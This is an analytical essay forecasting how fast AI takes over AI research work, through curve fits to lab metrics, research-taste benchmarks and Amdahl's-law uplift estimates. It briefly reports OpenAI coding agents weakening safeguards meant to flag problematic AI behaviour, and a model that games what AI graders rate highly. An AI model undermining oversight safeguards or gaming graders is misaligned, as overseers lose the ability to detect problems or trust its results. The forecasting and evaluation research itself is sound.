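### Other ceilings fit just as well

Once we choose a ceiling in Blackman's version of the curve, only the slope and midpoint remain unknown, and two readings always determine both. Any ceiling above the higher reading therefore fits exactly, with no error left over to compare. For merged code, this rules out a ceiling of 80% or less. Claude's share of led work and OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks are both still below 50%, so they allow ceilings of 50%, 80% and 100%:

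| Measure | Ceiling | Takeover time (10% to 90% of the ceiling) | Date of 90% of the ceiling | Value six months after the last reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work that Claude leads | 50% | 6.6 months | November 2026 | 49% |
| | 80% | 7.2 months | January 2027 | 76% |
| | 100% | 7.4 months | around February 2027 | 92% |
| OpenAI success, two-to-four-hour tasks | 50% | 12 months | September 2026 | 50% |
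| | 80% | 25 months | September 2027 | 63% |
| | 100% | 29 months | February 2028 | 68% |

A logistic curve fits the published numbers exactly with a ceiling of either 50% or 100%. If the ceiling is 50%, OpenAI's agents have almost stopped improving at these tasks, but if it is 100%, they are not yet halfway to it.

The ceiling hardly affects the takeover time for work that Claude leads, since most of the rise in the share's logit happened while the share was tiny, but it greatly affects forecasts of the share. In the invented series with five quarterly readings, ceilings of 50% and 100% gave forecasts within one percentage point of each other six months later. Here they are 43 points apart after six months, because the share is larger and rising much faster. Even by December 2026 the three curves give 47%, 68% and 79%. One more reading from Anthropic, with the same task list and judge, could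 rule out some of these ceilings. If that reading were low, it would take at least one more to tell whether the ceiling was lower or the slope just slower.

### Running time and spending

The running time of OpenAI's agents has no upper limit, but their share of the combined time of agents and people can't exceed 100%. If agents run for A hours for every human hour, their share is A/(1 + A), and the odds, share/(1 − share), are A. So if A grows exponentially, the share follows a logistic curve.

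We can test another fit against a later reading. Until June 2026, agents ran for less time than people worked, but by mid-August they ran for 3.1 times as long. If we take the ratio as 1 at the end of May, the slope is at least 0.45 per month. The curve then gives a ratio of at least 7.7 in mid-October, or 88% of the combined time. The Rundown AI reports 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher from OpenAI's November report, which is 85%. The forecast was about a third too high in running time but only three percentage points too high in share, so a plot of the share alone would hardly show the error. The comparison assumes that the new figure describes October and counts the same staff as the old one.

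Spending has grown even faster. Emberson, at Epoch AI, finds that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, has recently been doubling roughly every month. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily use rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $50 in April, $150 in June and $600 in late August. The median for October was $2,400.

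An analyst who had extrapolated the growth between April and June would have forecast roughly $700 for late August and $1,800 for mid-October, which is quite good for such fast growth. But use stayed between about $150 and $165 into July and then rose sharply. Willison guesses that this was when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Someone fitting an S-shaped curve in mid-July could easily have mistaken the pause for a ceiling, six weeks before use reached nearly four times that level.

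Monthly doubling can't continue for long. After another year of it, the median researcher would be using almost $10 million worth of agents a day. The limit will come from OpenAI's budget, its supply of chips or a lack of useful things for agents to do. The spending figures alone don't show at what level growth will stop, because spending isn't a share with a maximum of 100%.

We can get such a total by adding the cost of staff to the cost of agents. Suppose a researcher costs $2,400 per working day. Agents then made up 20% of the combined cost in August and 50% in October, and if their cost keeps doubling every month while salaries stay the same, the takeover time is 6.3 months. Doubling the assumed salary would only move every date one month later. The result would be the same if the agents spent all that money on failed attempts, so it shouldn't be read as a forecast of automation.

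### Why Kwa's takeover is slower

The parameters in Kwa's METR note imply takeover times of 2.6 to 7.2 years (31 to 86 months). Every fit above gives a shorter time. The longest is 29 months, for OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks.

Most of the gap probably comes from definitions. Kwa's share is closest to the fraction of working hours that AI replaces. The share of work that Claude leads counts a task only once AI has taken over most of it, so it leaves out the hours saved before then. Converting Anthropic's index into hours shows how much this matters. Suppose Claude saves half of the hours on tasks where it collaborates and four fifths on tasks it leads. In August, Claude collaborated on at least 64% of the work and led 26%, so it would have replaced about 53% of the hours. If in February it collaborated on 70% of the work and led almost none, it would have replaced 35%.

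Going from 35% to 53% in six months gives a takeover time of 36 months, well within Kwa's range. The same index gave 7.4 months when we counted led work. We invented the savings figures and the 70% for February. Changing that 70% to 60% or 80% gives takeover times of 2.3 or 4.2 years. But no unusual assumptions are needed to bring the index's result into Kwa's range, so Anthropic's steep rise is not strong evidence that Kwa's curve is too slow.

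A direct measurement of Kwa's share, f, would be better. In Kwa's model, uplift in the sense of extra researchers equals 1/(1 − f), so the note suggests asking lab employees about their uplift. Two surveys come close to this. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 people on Anthropic's research teams was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would without AI, which implies a share of 75%. For its November report, OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up, in theory, to have frontier agents for three months. The median answer was 40%, according to The Rundown AI. If a team of six with agents is worth a team of ten without them, the uplift is 1.67 and the share is 40%.

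These surveys can't give a slope for the logistic curve, because they come from different companies and ask different questions. Put in date order, they would show AI's share falling from 75% to 40%. Anthropic also expects that the true uplift in March was somewhat lower than its staff thought. If either company repeated its own survey every few months, the answers would at least be about the quantity in Kwa's equation.

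### How much depends on the measure, and how much on the curve?

We can separate the two by keeping the ceiling at 100% and fitting each pair of readings with both a logistic curve and a Gompertz curve, which approaches its ceiling more slowly.

| Measure | Logistic takeover time | 90% on the logistic curve | 90% on the Gompertz curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged code written by Claude | 14 months | around August 2026 | September 2026 |
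| Anthropic success, open-ended problems | 12 months | August 2026 | September 2026 |
| Work that Claude leads | 7 months | around February 2027 | August 2027 |
| OpenAI success, four-to-eight-hour tasks | 24 months | January 2028 | October 2028 |
| OpenAI success, two-to-four-hour tasks | 29 months | February 2028 | August 2028 |

The logistic dates vary by 18 months depending on the measure. Switching curves moves the date by about a month for the two measures that were already near 80%, and by six to nine months for the others. The Gompertz curve gives OpenAI's longer tasks a later date than its shorter ones, as one would expect, but with two readings for each, this is only a slight reason to prefer it.

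So if AI's share does go to 100%, most of the spread in dates comes from the choice of measure. Using hours as the measure would widen the gap. In the conversion above, Claude reaches 90% of the hours in January 2028, almost a year after it reaches 90% by led work, using the same index and the same kind of curve. If AI's share instead levels off at 80%, it never reaches 90% on any measure.

More readings would gradually settle the slope and ceiling of each series, but which series to use depends on the purpose of the forecast. Someone who wants to know when Anthropic will need fewer researchers should look at hours, even though the labs publish much better figures on code.

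## Are coding, experiment design and evaluation being taken over at the same pace?

AI's results look very different across research activities, so a single curve for a lab's research doesn't show how fast AI is taking over each one. Agents do best where someone can quickly check the result, which includes much of coding and a good part of experiment design. They do worst at deciding which research is worth doing.

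### Coding and operations

Success rates already differ widely within engineering. OpenAI's rates are 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for code that serves finished models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) dates these rates to the period from August 1 to October 18, 2026. They are 2.4 apart on the logit scale. If agents improved at 0.15 per month on that scale, the slope for OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks, they would need about 16 months to get from the lower rate to the higher one.

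Researchers' choices about what to delegate may explain part of the gap, but the work itself plausibly contributes too. Code that serves a model has to fit into a large existing system, and instructions leave out much of what makes it good or bad. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, finds that models still struggle to infer what users want, respect unstated constraints and foresee the long-term effects of their changes. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) tests this with large changes to real projects. A solution scores zero if it fails certain essential requirements. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the previous version of the test, which had smaller tasks and lower standards.

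Models do far better when the goal is fixed and the result can be timed. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Its model averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025 and about 52 times by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. So even coding covers several activities that AI may take over years apart.

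AI has taken over planning the least. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by Epoch AI's six phases of research and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text in both January and August 2026. That is weak evidence by itself, because an experiment chosen in a paragraph can take thousands of lines to code. The company's description of who does what is more informative. OpenAI says that people still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

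### Designing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides the best evidence on experiment design, which it tests separately from coding. It uses eight open-ended problems of the kind AI labs work on, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model under test describes an experiment in words. A coding agent, the same one in every run, writes the code, carries out the experiment on a single chip and reports the result. The model then proposes the next experiment, and continues until it has used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours have passed.

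Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, who worked under the same limits and could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. They compared models with the best expert attempt on each problem. If that expert needed 40 hours of chip time to reach a score and a model needed 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Before that, doubling took 14 months.

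A multiplier has no upper limit, so turning it into a share of the work requires further assumptions. We assume that a lab hands over each experiment-design problem once AI's multiplier on that problem passes 1. Multipliers on different problems in the test often differ by orders of magnitude, so we also assume that they are spread around the average with a standard deviation of a factor of ten. AI's share then rises from 10% to 90% in about eight doublings of the average multiplier. That takes two years at the recent pace, but more than nine at the pace before December 2025.

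Other measurements by Jaffe and Sherburn give a slower pace. If we ignore chip time and compare only final scores, the best models' results relative to the experts' have doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. They also asked models to predict an experiment's score before seeing it, because nobody needs to run an experiment whose result they can predict. They fitted a logistic curve that starts at the error of a forecaster who always repeats the last score and ends at the error caused by random variation between runs of the same experiment. They estimated this limit by repeating 24 experiments nine times each, so it is measured rather than fitted, which is rare in this field. Models have closed half of the gap, and the curve projects that they will close 90% of it by October 2030. That implies a takeover time of at least eight years.

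METR's researchers seem to face a similar difficulty. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

The problems in *TasteVal* are easier to score than most research, so Jaffe and Sherburn repeated four of them without telling the models how the results would be scored. The multipliers of two models roughly halved, though four problems are too few to be sure of the drop. At the recent pace, a halving sets AI back by only three months. The older and newer models lost about the same proportion, so there is no sign that progress is slower when the scoring method is withheld.

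Anthropic ran a smaller test on its own researchers' work. It found 129 moments in real sessions where a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed models everything up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the person had made the better suggestion. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and the best model of April 2026 won 64%. Anthropic chose moments when people had made poor decisions, so 64% doesn't mean that Claude has better judgment than its researchers. The rise is more meaningful, although with 129 cases each percentage has a margin of error of about eight points.

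### Evaluation and judgment

Agents are already good at watching runs, but the evidence on the other parts of evaluation is mixed. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method, models built their own tests in almost every run. Claude Opus 4.5 usually built them from training data it had set aside, and they often predicted the real scores poorly. The newer Opus 5.0 often looked for public data similar to what it expected in the hidden test.

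AI is still weak at interpreting results. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it could easily mistake random variation for a real improvement.

Anthropic also uses Claude to review code. It estimates that an automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs that its engineers missed and that later caused incidents on its website.

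A lab may decide to keep people in this work even when AI does it well. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed in October that two of its coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior. A company worried about such incidents could require people to approve every safety evaluation, which would keep the share of work AI does autonomously well below 100%.

Judging which research is worth doing is the hardest part to test. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by Claude. For each research question, four researchers scored the proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. In the final test, a model picks the better proposal in each of 92 pairs where the researchers felt confident and gave the two proposals clearly different scores.

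Claude Fable 5 did best, agreeing with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree on 77%. Guessing would give 50%, and each model's margin of error is about ten percentage points, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of agents.

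There are reasons to be cautious about these scores. Fable 5 reached 69% on pairs that answered different research questions. On pairs that answered the same question, models may have given too much weight to how directly each proposal addressed it. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that either they or the models had enough time to judge the proposals carefully.

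### Why TasteVal and TASTE disagree

The best model does better than experts on *TasteVal* but well below them on *TASTE*. Both results could be right, because a model can learn from its mistakes in *TasteVal* but not in *TASTE*. Someone who picks the better of two ideas only 60% of the time can still find the better one by trying both. That works when each trial takes a few hours on one chip, but it is a poor way to choose between two projects that would each occupy a team for a year.

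The tests also define success differently, since a good choice in *TasteVal* is one that leads to a good result, while in *TASTE* it is one that researchers agree with, and researchers can be wrong. Suppose one proposal in each pair is better, and that the researchers who set the answers and those who check them make independent errors at the same rate. If they agree 77% of the time, each is right about 87% of the time. A model that always picked the better proposal would then also score only 87%, and a model that scored 60% would be picking the better proposal 64% of the time. Disagreement between people therefore explains only a small part of the models' poor results.

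*TasteVal* also leaves out the choice of problem. *TastyBench*, an earlier attempt to measure research taste, describes one part of it as choosing how to approach a problem. Jaffe and Sherburn measured that part, whereas *TASTE* comes closer to measuring the choice of problem itself.

The subject matter probably explains less. *TASTE* is about safety research, but agents do well at safety research too when a benchmark replaces the human judge. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked teams of five Claude agents to fix ten problems in small AI models, such as deception and flattery. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one chip, checked the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7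 times larger.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 experienced researchers, who submitted ideas for seven of the ten problems. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. For deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score and the researchers closed 20%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair to the researchers, who couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents could choose the best of roughly 150 attempts. More surprisingly, agents did no better when they started from a researcher's idea than when they chose their own.

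In the earlier *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents study how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The agents recovered 97% of the performance lost to weak supervision, while two human researchers recovered 23%, though Anthropic says the result did not transfer cleanly to its full-size models. In both projects, people chose the problem and decided how to score it. This took little of the total time, so a measure based on hours would show AI doing nearly all of the work.

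### Adding up logistic curves

These differences matter for forecasting because a sum of logistic curves is generally not logistic. Suppose that coding takes up half of a lab's work, experiment design 30% and judgment 20%, where judgment means choosing problems and deciding which results to trust. AI takes over each along a logistic curve with a slope of 3 per year, or a takeover time of about 18 months. The midpoints are at the start of 2026 for coding, 2028 for experiment design and 2032 for judgment. A forecaster who sees only the totals for 2025 and 2026 fits a single curve to them with a ceiling of 100%:

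| Start of year | Coding | Experiment design | Judgment | True total | Single fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5% | 0% | 0% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| 2026 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| 2027 | 95% | 5% | 0% | 49% | 82% |
| 2028 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 65% | 98% |
| 2030 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| 2032 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 90% | 100% |

The fitted curve reaches 90% in April 2027, almost five years too early, because the forecaster assumed AI would take over the rest of the work as fast as it took over coding. The forecaster measured both totals perfectly and was right that AI would eventually do everything.

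A little algebra shows why this happens. Let fᵢ be AI's share of activity i and wᵢ the activity's weight, so that the total share is f = Σwᵢfᵢ. Each activity follows dfᵢ/dt = k fᵢ(1 − fᵢ). Adding them up gives

df/dt = k[f(1 − f) − V]

where V = Σwᵢ(fᵢ − f)² is the variance of AI's share across the activities. If AI has the same share of every activity, V is zero and the total is logistic. Otherwise the total grows more slowly than a logistic curve with slope k. In the example, the slope of the total's logit falls from 2.9 per year at the start of 2025 to 1.0 in 2028 and 0.02 in 2030, when AI has finished two activities and barely begun the last. By 2032 it is back up to 1.7.

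Letting the ceiling vary makes the forecast wrong in the other direction. A curve with a free ceiling fits the totals for 2025, 2026 and 2027 exactly and levels off at 52%, but the true total passes 52% about three months later. A curve fitted to the totals for 2028, 2029 and 2030 levels off at 80%, just before AI starts to take over judgment.

If the midpoints of a lab's many activities cluster around one date, the total can still come close to a logistic curve, though a flatter one than the curve for any single activity. The total fits a logistic curve poorly when large groups of tasks are far apart in difficulty, and the results for research taste suggest that AI labs may have such groups.

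Anthropic's index of work that Claude leads rose between February and August 2026 much like the first two totals in the table. If Claude mostly led coding and the monitoring of runs, the single-curve forecast of 90% around February 2027 could be wrong for the same reason. The company already rates each kind of task separately, so it could publish a separate series for each of a few groups of tasks.

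Forecasters could then fit a curve to each group and add the curves up. This would work well for coding, which has plenty of data, but not for judgment, which AI has hardly begun to take over. Judgment has no slope to measure yet, so forecasters would have to guess the midpoint of its curve. The weights may also change as people move to work that AI can't do. Even so, it is better to state the guess about judgment openly than to leave it implicit in a curve fitted mostly to coding.

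### Will judgment take much longer?

Those who expect judgment to lag mostly point to the lack of feedback. A computer can check whether code runs, but it may take a year to learn whether a research direction was a good choice. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that an AI trained mainly on the results of experiments would become good at conceptual work only by luck. People may also fail to notice when it is bad at it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that automated safety research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe even if no AI tries to deceive them. AI's share of the work could then rise as forecast while the quality of the research fell.

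The judgment of one recent model, GPT-6.2 Astra, seems to lag behind its other abilities. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that it solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted, and is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. This is one writer's impression of a new model, though Mowshowitz reports that most other users' feedback was negative too.

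Jaffe and Sherburn's check for original ideas adds only weak support for this view. They classified 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a component that was missing from the existing literature, but the human experts' submissions had none either. The problems may not have required invention, so we can't tell from this check whether models are worse at it than people.

The opposite view is that AI will learn research taste through the same training as other skills. Anthropic compares it to explaining why a joke is funny, which AI systems at first could not do but later learned. It also argues that ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart, and that most progress between them comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Jaffe and Sherburn note that AI companies may not yet be training models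 specifically for experimental taste. If so, the recent gains are a side effect of general improvement and could speed up once companies try. The commenter who doubted that training on experiments would be enough also expected market pressure to make AI good at conceptual work, because ordinary science depends on such work.

Anthropic concedes that it is unclear whether current methods can produce this kind of judgment. The evidence for fast progress is fairly good where an experiment can correct a bad decision within hours or days. There is hardly any evidence about choosing a lab's research program, apart from a test of 92 pairs on which most models do little better than chance. It seems reasonable to expect a lag there, but nobody has the data to show whether it will last one year or ten.

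The length of the lag strongly affects forecasts. Jaffe and Sherburn put their measured rate of improvement into the AI Futures Model, assuming that the parts of research taste they did not test improve equally fast. This moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast.

Totals for a whole lab would not settle the dispute in time to be useful. If the midpoint for judgment in the invented lab were 2029 instead of 2032, AI would reach 90% of all the work nearly three years sooner, in January 2029. But at the start of 2028, its share of the work would be 66% instead of 65%.

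## Does automating more of the work speed up research, and does that bend the curve?

The curves were fitted to the labs' figures on the assumption that the slope stays constant as AI takes over. It might not stay constant in AI R&D, because AI is taking over the work that produces the next AI. The slope is k = r/s, where r is the rate at which AI's ability grows and s is the spread of task difficulties, so faster research steepens the curve by raising r. How much steeper the curve gets depends on how much AI speeds up research when it does half of the work, or nine tenths.

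### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a calculation helps only until the other parts take up nearly all the time. Suppose a research project takes 100 hours and AI does a fraction f of it instantly. People still need 100 × (1 − f) hours, so

speed-up = 1/(1 − f)

The project goes twice as fast when f is 50%, 10 times as fast at 90% and 100 times as fast at 99%, so each extra percentage point of automation adds more speed than the one before. Because the formula covers only people's work, not compute, the result is a researcher uplift rather than an R&D speed-up.

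AI's part of the work always takes some time, because people have to give instructions and check results. If AI does a fraction f of the work g times as fast, the uplift is 1/(1 − f + f/g). When instructing and checking take a tenth of the original time, g is 10. Automating 90% of the work gives an uplift of 5.3, and automating all of it gives only 10.

Amdahl's law also assumes that research needs its ingredients in fixed proportions. In practice a team might run more experiments to make up for thinking less carefully about each one. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well this works. Kwa uses a standard formula in which β is the fraction of time that the sped-up work took before AI, and researchers always divide their time in the best way:

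U = [β g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

With σ at 0 this is Amdahl's law, and as σ approaches 1 it becomes g^β, the Cobb-Douglas result.

| Share of work that AI speeds up | Instant, σ = 0 | 10 times faster, σ = 0 | 10 times faster, σ = 0.5 | 10 times faster, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 90% | 10 | 5.3 | 6.8 | 7.9 |
| 99% | 100 | 9.2 | 9.6 | 9.8 |

The elasticity matters a lot when AI speeds up half of the work, but hardly at all when it speeds up 99%. At that point, the time people spend on checking matters much more.

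The same logic applies between teams. If the people who prepare data work four times as fast and the people who run the training do not, finished data piles up. A survey that averages everyone's personal speed-up won't account for this bottleneck. But the loss should shrink as the company moves staff to the slower team.

### From lines of code to uplift

Kwa's July 2026 estimate of Anthropic's uplift, 8^0.5 or 2.83 from an eightfold rise in merged code, used the Cobb-Douglas formula, in which the elasticity is 1. One would expect the result to depend heavily on the elasticity, which nobody has measured for AI research. It turns out that it barely does:

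| Elasticity between code and other work | Implied gain in coding speed | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

An eightfold rise in total code implies about the same uplift whether code is a good or a poor substitute for thinking, because researchers can change how long they spend coding as it gets faster. If code is a poor substitute, they will soon have enough of it and turn to other things. Total code could then rise eightfold only if coding had become enormously faster, which would free most of their time for thinking. If code is a good substitute, they will spend nearly all day coding, so a modest gain in speed is enough to explain the rise.

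This works so well partly by luck. For elasticities near 1, Kwa shows that the logarithm of the uplift changes by about

β(1 − β) × [−ln M + (ln M)²/2] × (σ − 1)

where M is the growth in code. The bracket is zero when ln M is 2, which makes M about 7.4, and Anthropic's 8 happens to be close. If code per person doubled again, to 16 times the old level, elasticities from 0.5 to 2 would give uplifts from 3.2 to 4.9. The method will therefore become less reliable as automation proceeds.

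Strict Amdahl's law does not fit the eightfold rise in code output. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, and half of the time went to code, code output could at most double, because every experiment would still need its hours of thinking. Kwa concludes that code and other work can replace each other to some extent, with an elasticity of at least 0.5. But this assumes that researchers write only code that is worth their time. If research does need fixed proportions, the same eightfold rise would mean that at least three quarters of the code adds nothing.

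Kwa also tried a version in which AI speeds up routine code much more than code where mistakes have serious consequences. That version gives an uplift of 2.33 to 2.66, or 1.84 to 2.08 after also adjusting for AI's wordier code. But if AI makes everything besides coding 1.3 times as fast, the estimate of 2.83 rises to 3.22. Kwa settles on about 2.5. Anthropic itself thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity.

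### From uplift to the pace of progress

Kwa converted the uplift of 2.83 into an R&D speed-up of 1.77 using Ryan Greenblatt's exponents, 0.55 for labor and 0.45 for compute. Kwa's preferred uplift of 2.5 gives a speed-up of 1.66.

Anthropic's own assessment sounded much lower. Its *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) described AI's effect as "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling" of the company's overall pace, and as concentrated in engineering rather than research judgment. Kwa thinks the two estimates probably differ because one measures uplift and the other overall speed-up.

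The gap shrinks further if the exponents apply only to software progress, which is how Tadepalli (2026) uses the same formula in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. AI systems also improve because companies train them with more chips, and faster researchers don't directly speed that up. At the growth rates Kwa uses elsewhere, 5x a year for software and 2.6x for compute, software accounts for about 63% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic's code output was 5.8 times the old level, which gives an uplift of 2.41 and makes software progress 1.62 times as fast. Overall progress would then be only about 1.4 times as fast, which is less than double.

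Anthropic staff reported a fourfold gain in the survey, but a Redwood Research post about it calls a true fourfold uplift very unlikely and gives a lower guess of about 1.55x. With Greenblatt's exponents, a 1.55x uplift gives a speed-up of 1.27x.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, runs the calculation in reverse to estimate the uplift needed to double the overall pace. Software would have to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast, since it is only one of two sources of progress. If experiments and labor matter equally for software, labor would have to become 4 to 9 times as productive. Keeping up the doubled pace for several months might take about a 10-fold gain in labor productivity, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra notes that this is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic staff now report informally, though such reports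 have been unreliable before.

Doubling the pace of progress requires an uplift of 3.5 with Greenblatt's exponents and about 10 in Cotra's calculation. Under Amdahl's law, an uplift of 3.5 means that AI has replaced about 72% of working hours, and 10 means 90%. At a slope of 0.9 per year, the middle of Kwa's range, going from 72% to 90% would take about 17 months. Even a perfect measurement of the pace of progress would therefore leave AI's position on the logistic curve uncertain by more than a year.

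### METR's measurement

METR instead measured how fast Anthropic's models had improved. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, and Anthropic keeps its own version, called AECI. METR compared the growth of AECI scores since October 2025 with their growth from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny reports that the recent rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR added that a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

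AP (2026) summarized the finding as showing that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's conclusion is narrower because it covers only well-specified tasks. Models could improve twice as fast at these tasks without improving any faster at choosing research directions.

METR had access to unreleased models, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. According to Mowshowitz, these newer models make it hard to believe that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at the old rate, as one could argue from public models alone. In a logistic forecast, a single jump would move the midpoint earlier without changing the slope, while a lasting increase in pace would steepen the slope. The two are hard to tell apart when few models have followed the change. In April, Anthropic's trend lines gave an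 acceleration of 1.86 if the break came at Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 if it came at Claude Opus 4.6.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

METR's estimate that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration is less certain than the acceleration itself. Lorica reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it, but thinks that factors other than AI played a larger part in late 2025. Progress has sped up for other reasons before. When Epoch AI tested how well several kinds of trend predicted data they had not been fitted to, three of four measures of capability showed an acceleration, apparently driven by reasoning models,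 which work through a problem at length before answering. METR's baseline already includes the first of these models, so their arrival can't explain the change since October 2025, but some later advance in training might.

Tadepalli makes a different objection, that when researchers become more productive, each experiment is worth more, so a company has good reason to give them more chips. Allowing for this extra research compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. If labor and research compute grew by the same factor, labor would account for 55% of the faster software progress by Greenblatt's exponents. Research compute is separate from the compute used to train the final models, so METR's confidence about training compute doesn't rule out this objection. But if the company bought the chips because AI had made its researchers faster, AI is still an indirect cause. The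 distinction matters mostly for what happens next, since the number of agents can grow faster than the number of chips.

If we accept METR's 80%, AI is responsible for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so its speed-up is about 1.7. Kwa gets 1.77 from code, but the code figures give only about 1.5 on METR's measure, which includes progress from training compute. The estimates are compatible given their margins of error, but they don't closely confirm each other.

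Anthropic redacted the evidence about causes. The result surprised both METR's team and Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Mowshowitz. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks it shows that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold its safety policy sets for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic says it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

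If ability really is rising 1.9 times as fast and the spread of task difficulties hasn't changed, the slope is also 1.9 times as steep. A takeover that would have taken five years at the old pace would now take 2.6. The ends of METR's interval give 3.3 and 1.8 years.

### Feedback steepens the curve

A one-time change of slope would be easy to handle, since a forecaster could simply refit the line. Feedback is harder, because the slope then keeps rising as AI's share grows. To see its effect, let k₀ be the slope that the curve would have if AI gave researchers no help, and multiply it by the R&D speed-up. Amdahl's law and Greenblatt's labor exponent give a speed-up of (1 − f)^(−0.55), so

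df/dt = k₀ f(1 − f)^0.45

In Fisher and Pry's equation the exponent on 1 − f is 1. With the smaller exponent, growth no longer fades near the end, and the share reaches 100% at a definite date. Using k₀ = 1 per year:

| | 10% to 50% | 50% to 90% | 90% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant slope | 2.2 years | 2.2 years | 2.4 years |
| AI speeds up software progress only | 2.0 years | 1.3 years | 0.6 years |
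| AI speeds up all progress | 1.8 years | 1.0 years | 0.4 years |

The middle row again assumes that software accounts for 63% of progress. In both rows with feedback, the second half of the takeover is much shorter than the first, whereas in a Gompertz curve it is longer.

This feedback effect would be hard to see in the early data. It raises the slope by at most 6% when AI does 10% of the work, and by at most 17% when AI does 25%. The measurement errors in the labs' figures are much larger than that. The bend would become obvious only after most of the takeover had happened.

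Cotra's most alarming forecast, superintelligence within a year, is a naive extrapolation from about one year of faster progress. It relies on the same loop, in which faster research brings more capable AI, which speeds up research again. The forecast holds only if nothing else slows that loop.

### Compute, checking and harder problems flatten it

Greenblatt's formula is generous to labor, since it lets extra researchers always make up for missing chips. Suppose that the elasticity between labor and compute is 0.5 instead of 1, with the same weights. If compute stays fixed and labor becomes L times as productive, the speed-up is

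1/(0.45 + 0.55/L)

This has the form of Amdahl's law, with compute as the part that AI can't accelerate. The speed-up therefore can't exceed 2.2, however large the uplift. An uplift of 10 gives a speed-up of 2.0, compared with 3.5 under Greenblatt's formula. The two formulas give fairly similar results for uplifts up to about 3 (Kwa's 2.83 gives 1.55 here and 1.77 under Greenblatt's), so today's evidence can't easily show which is right.

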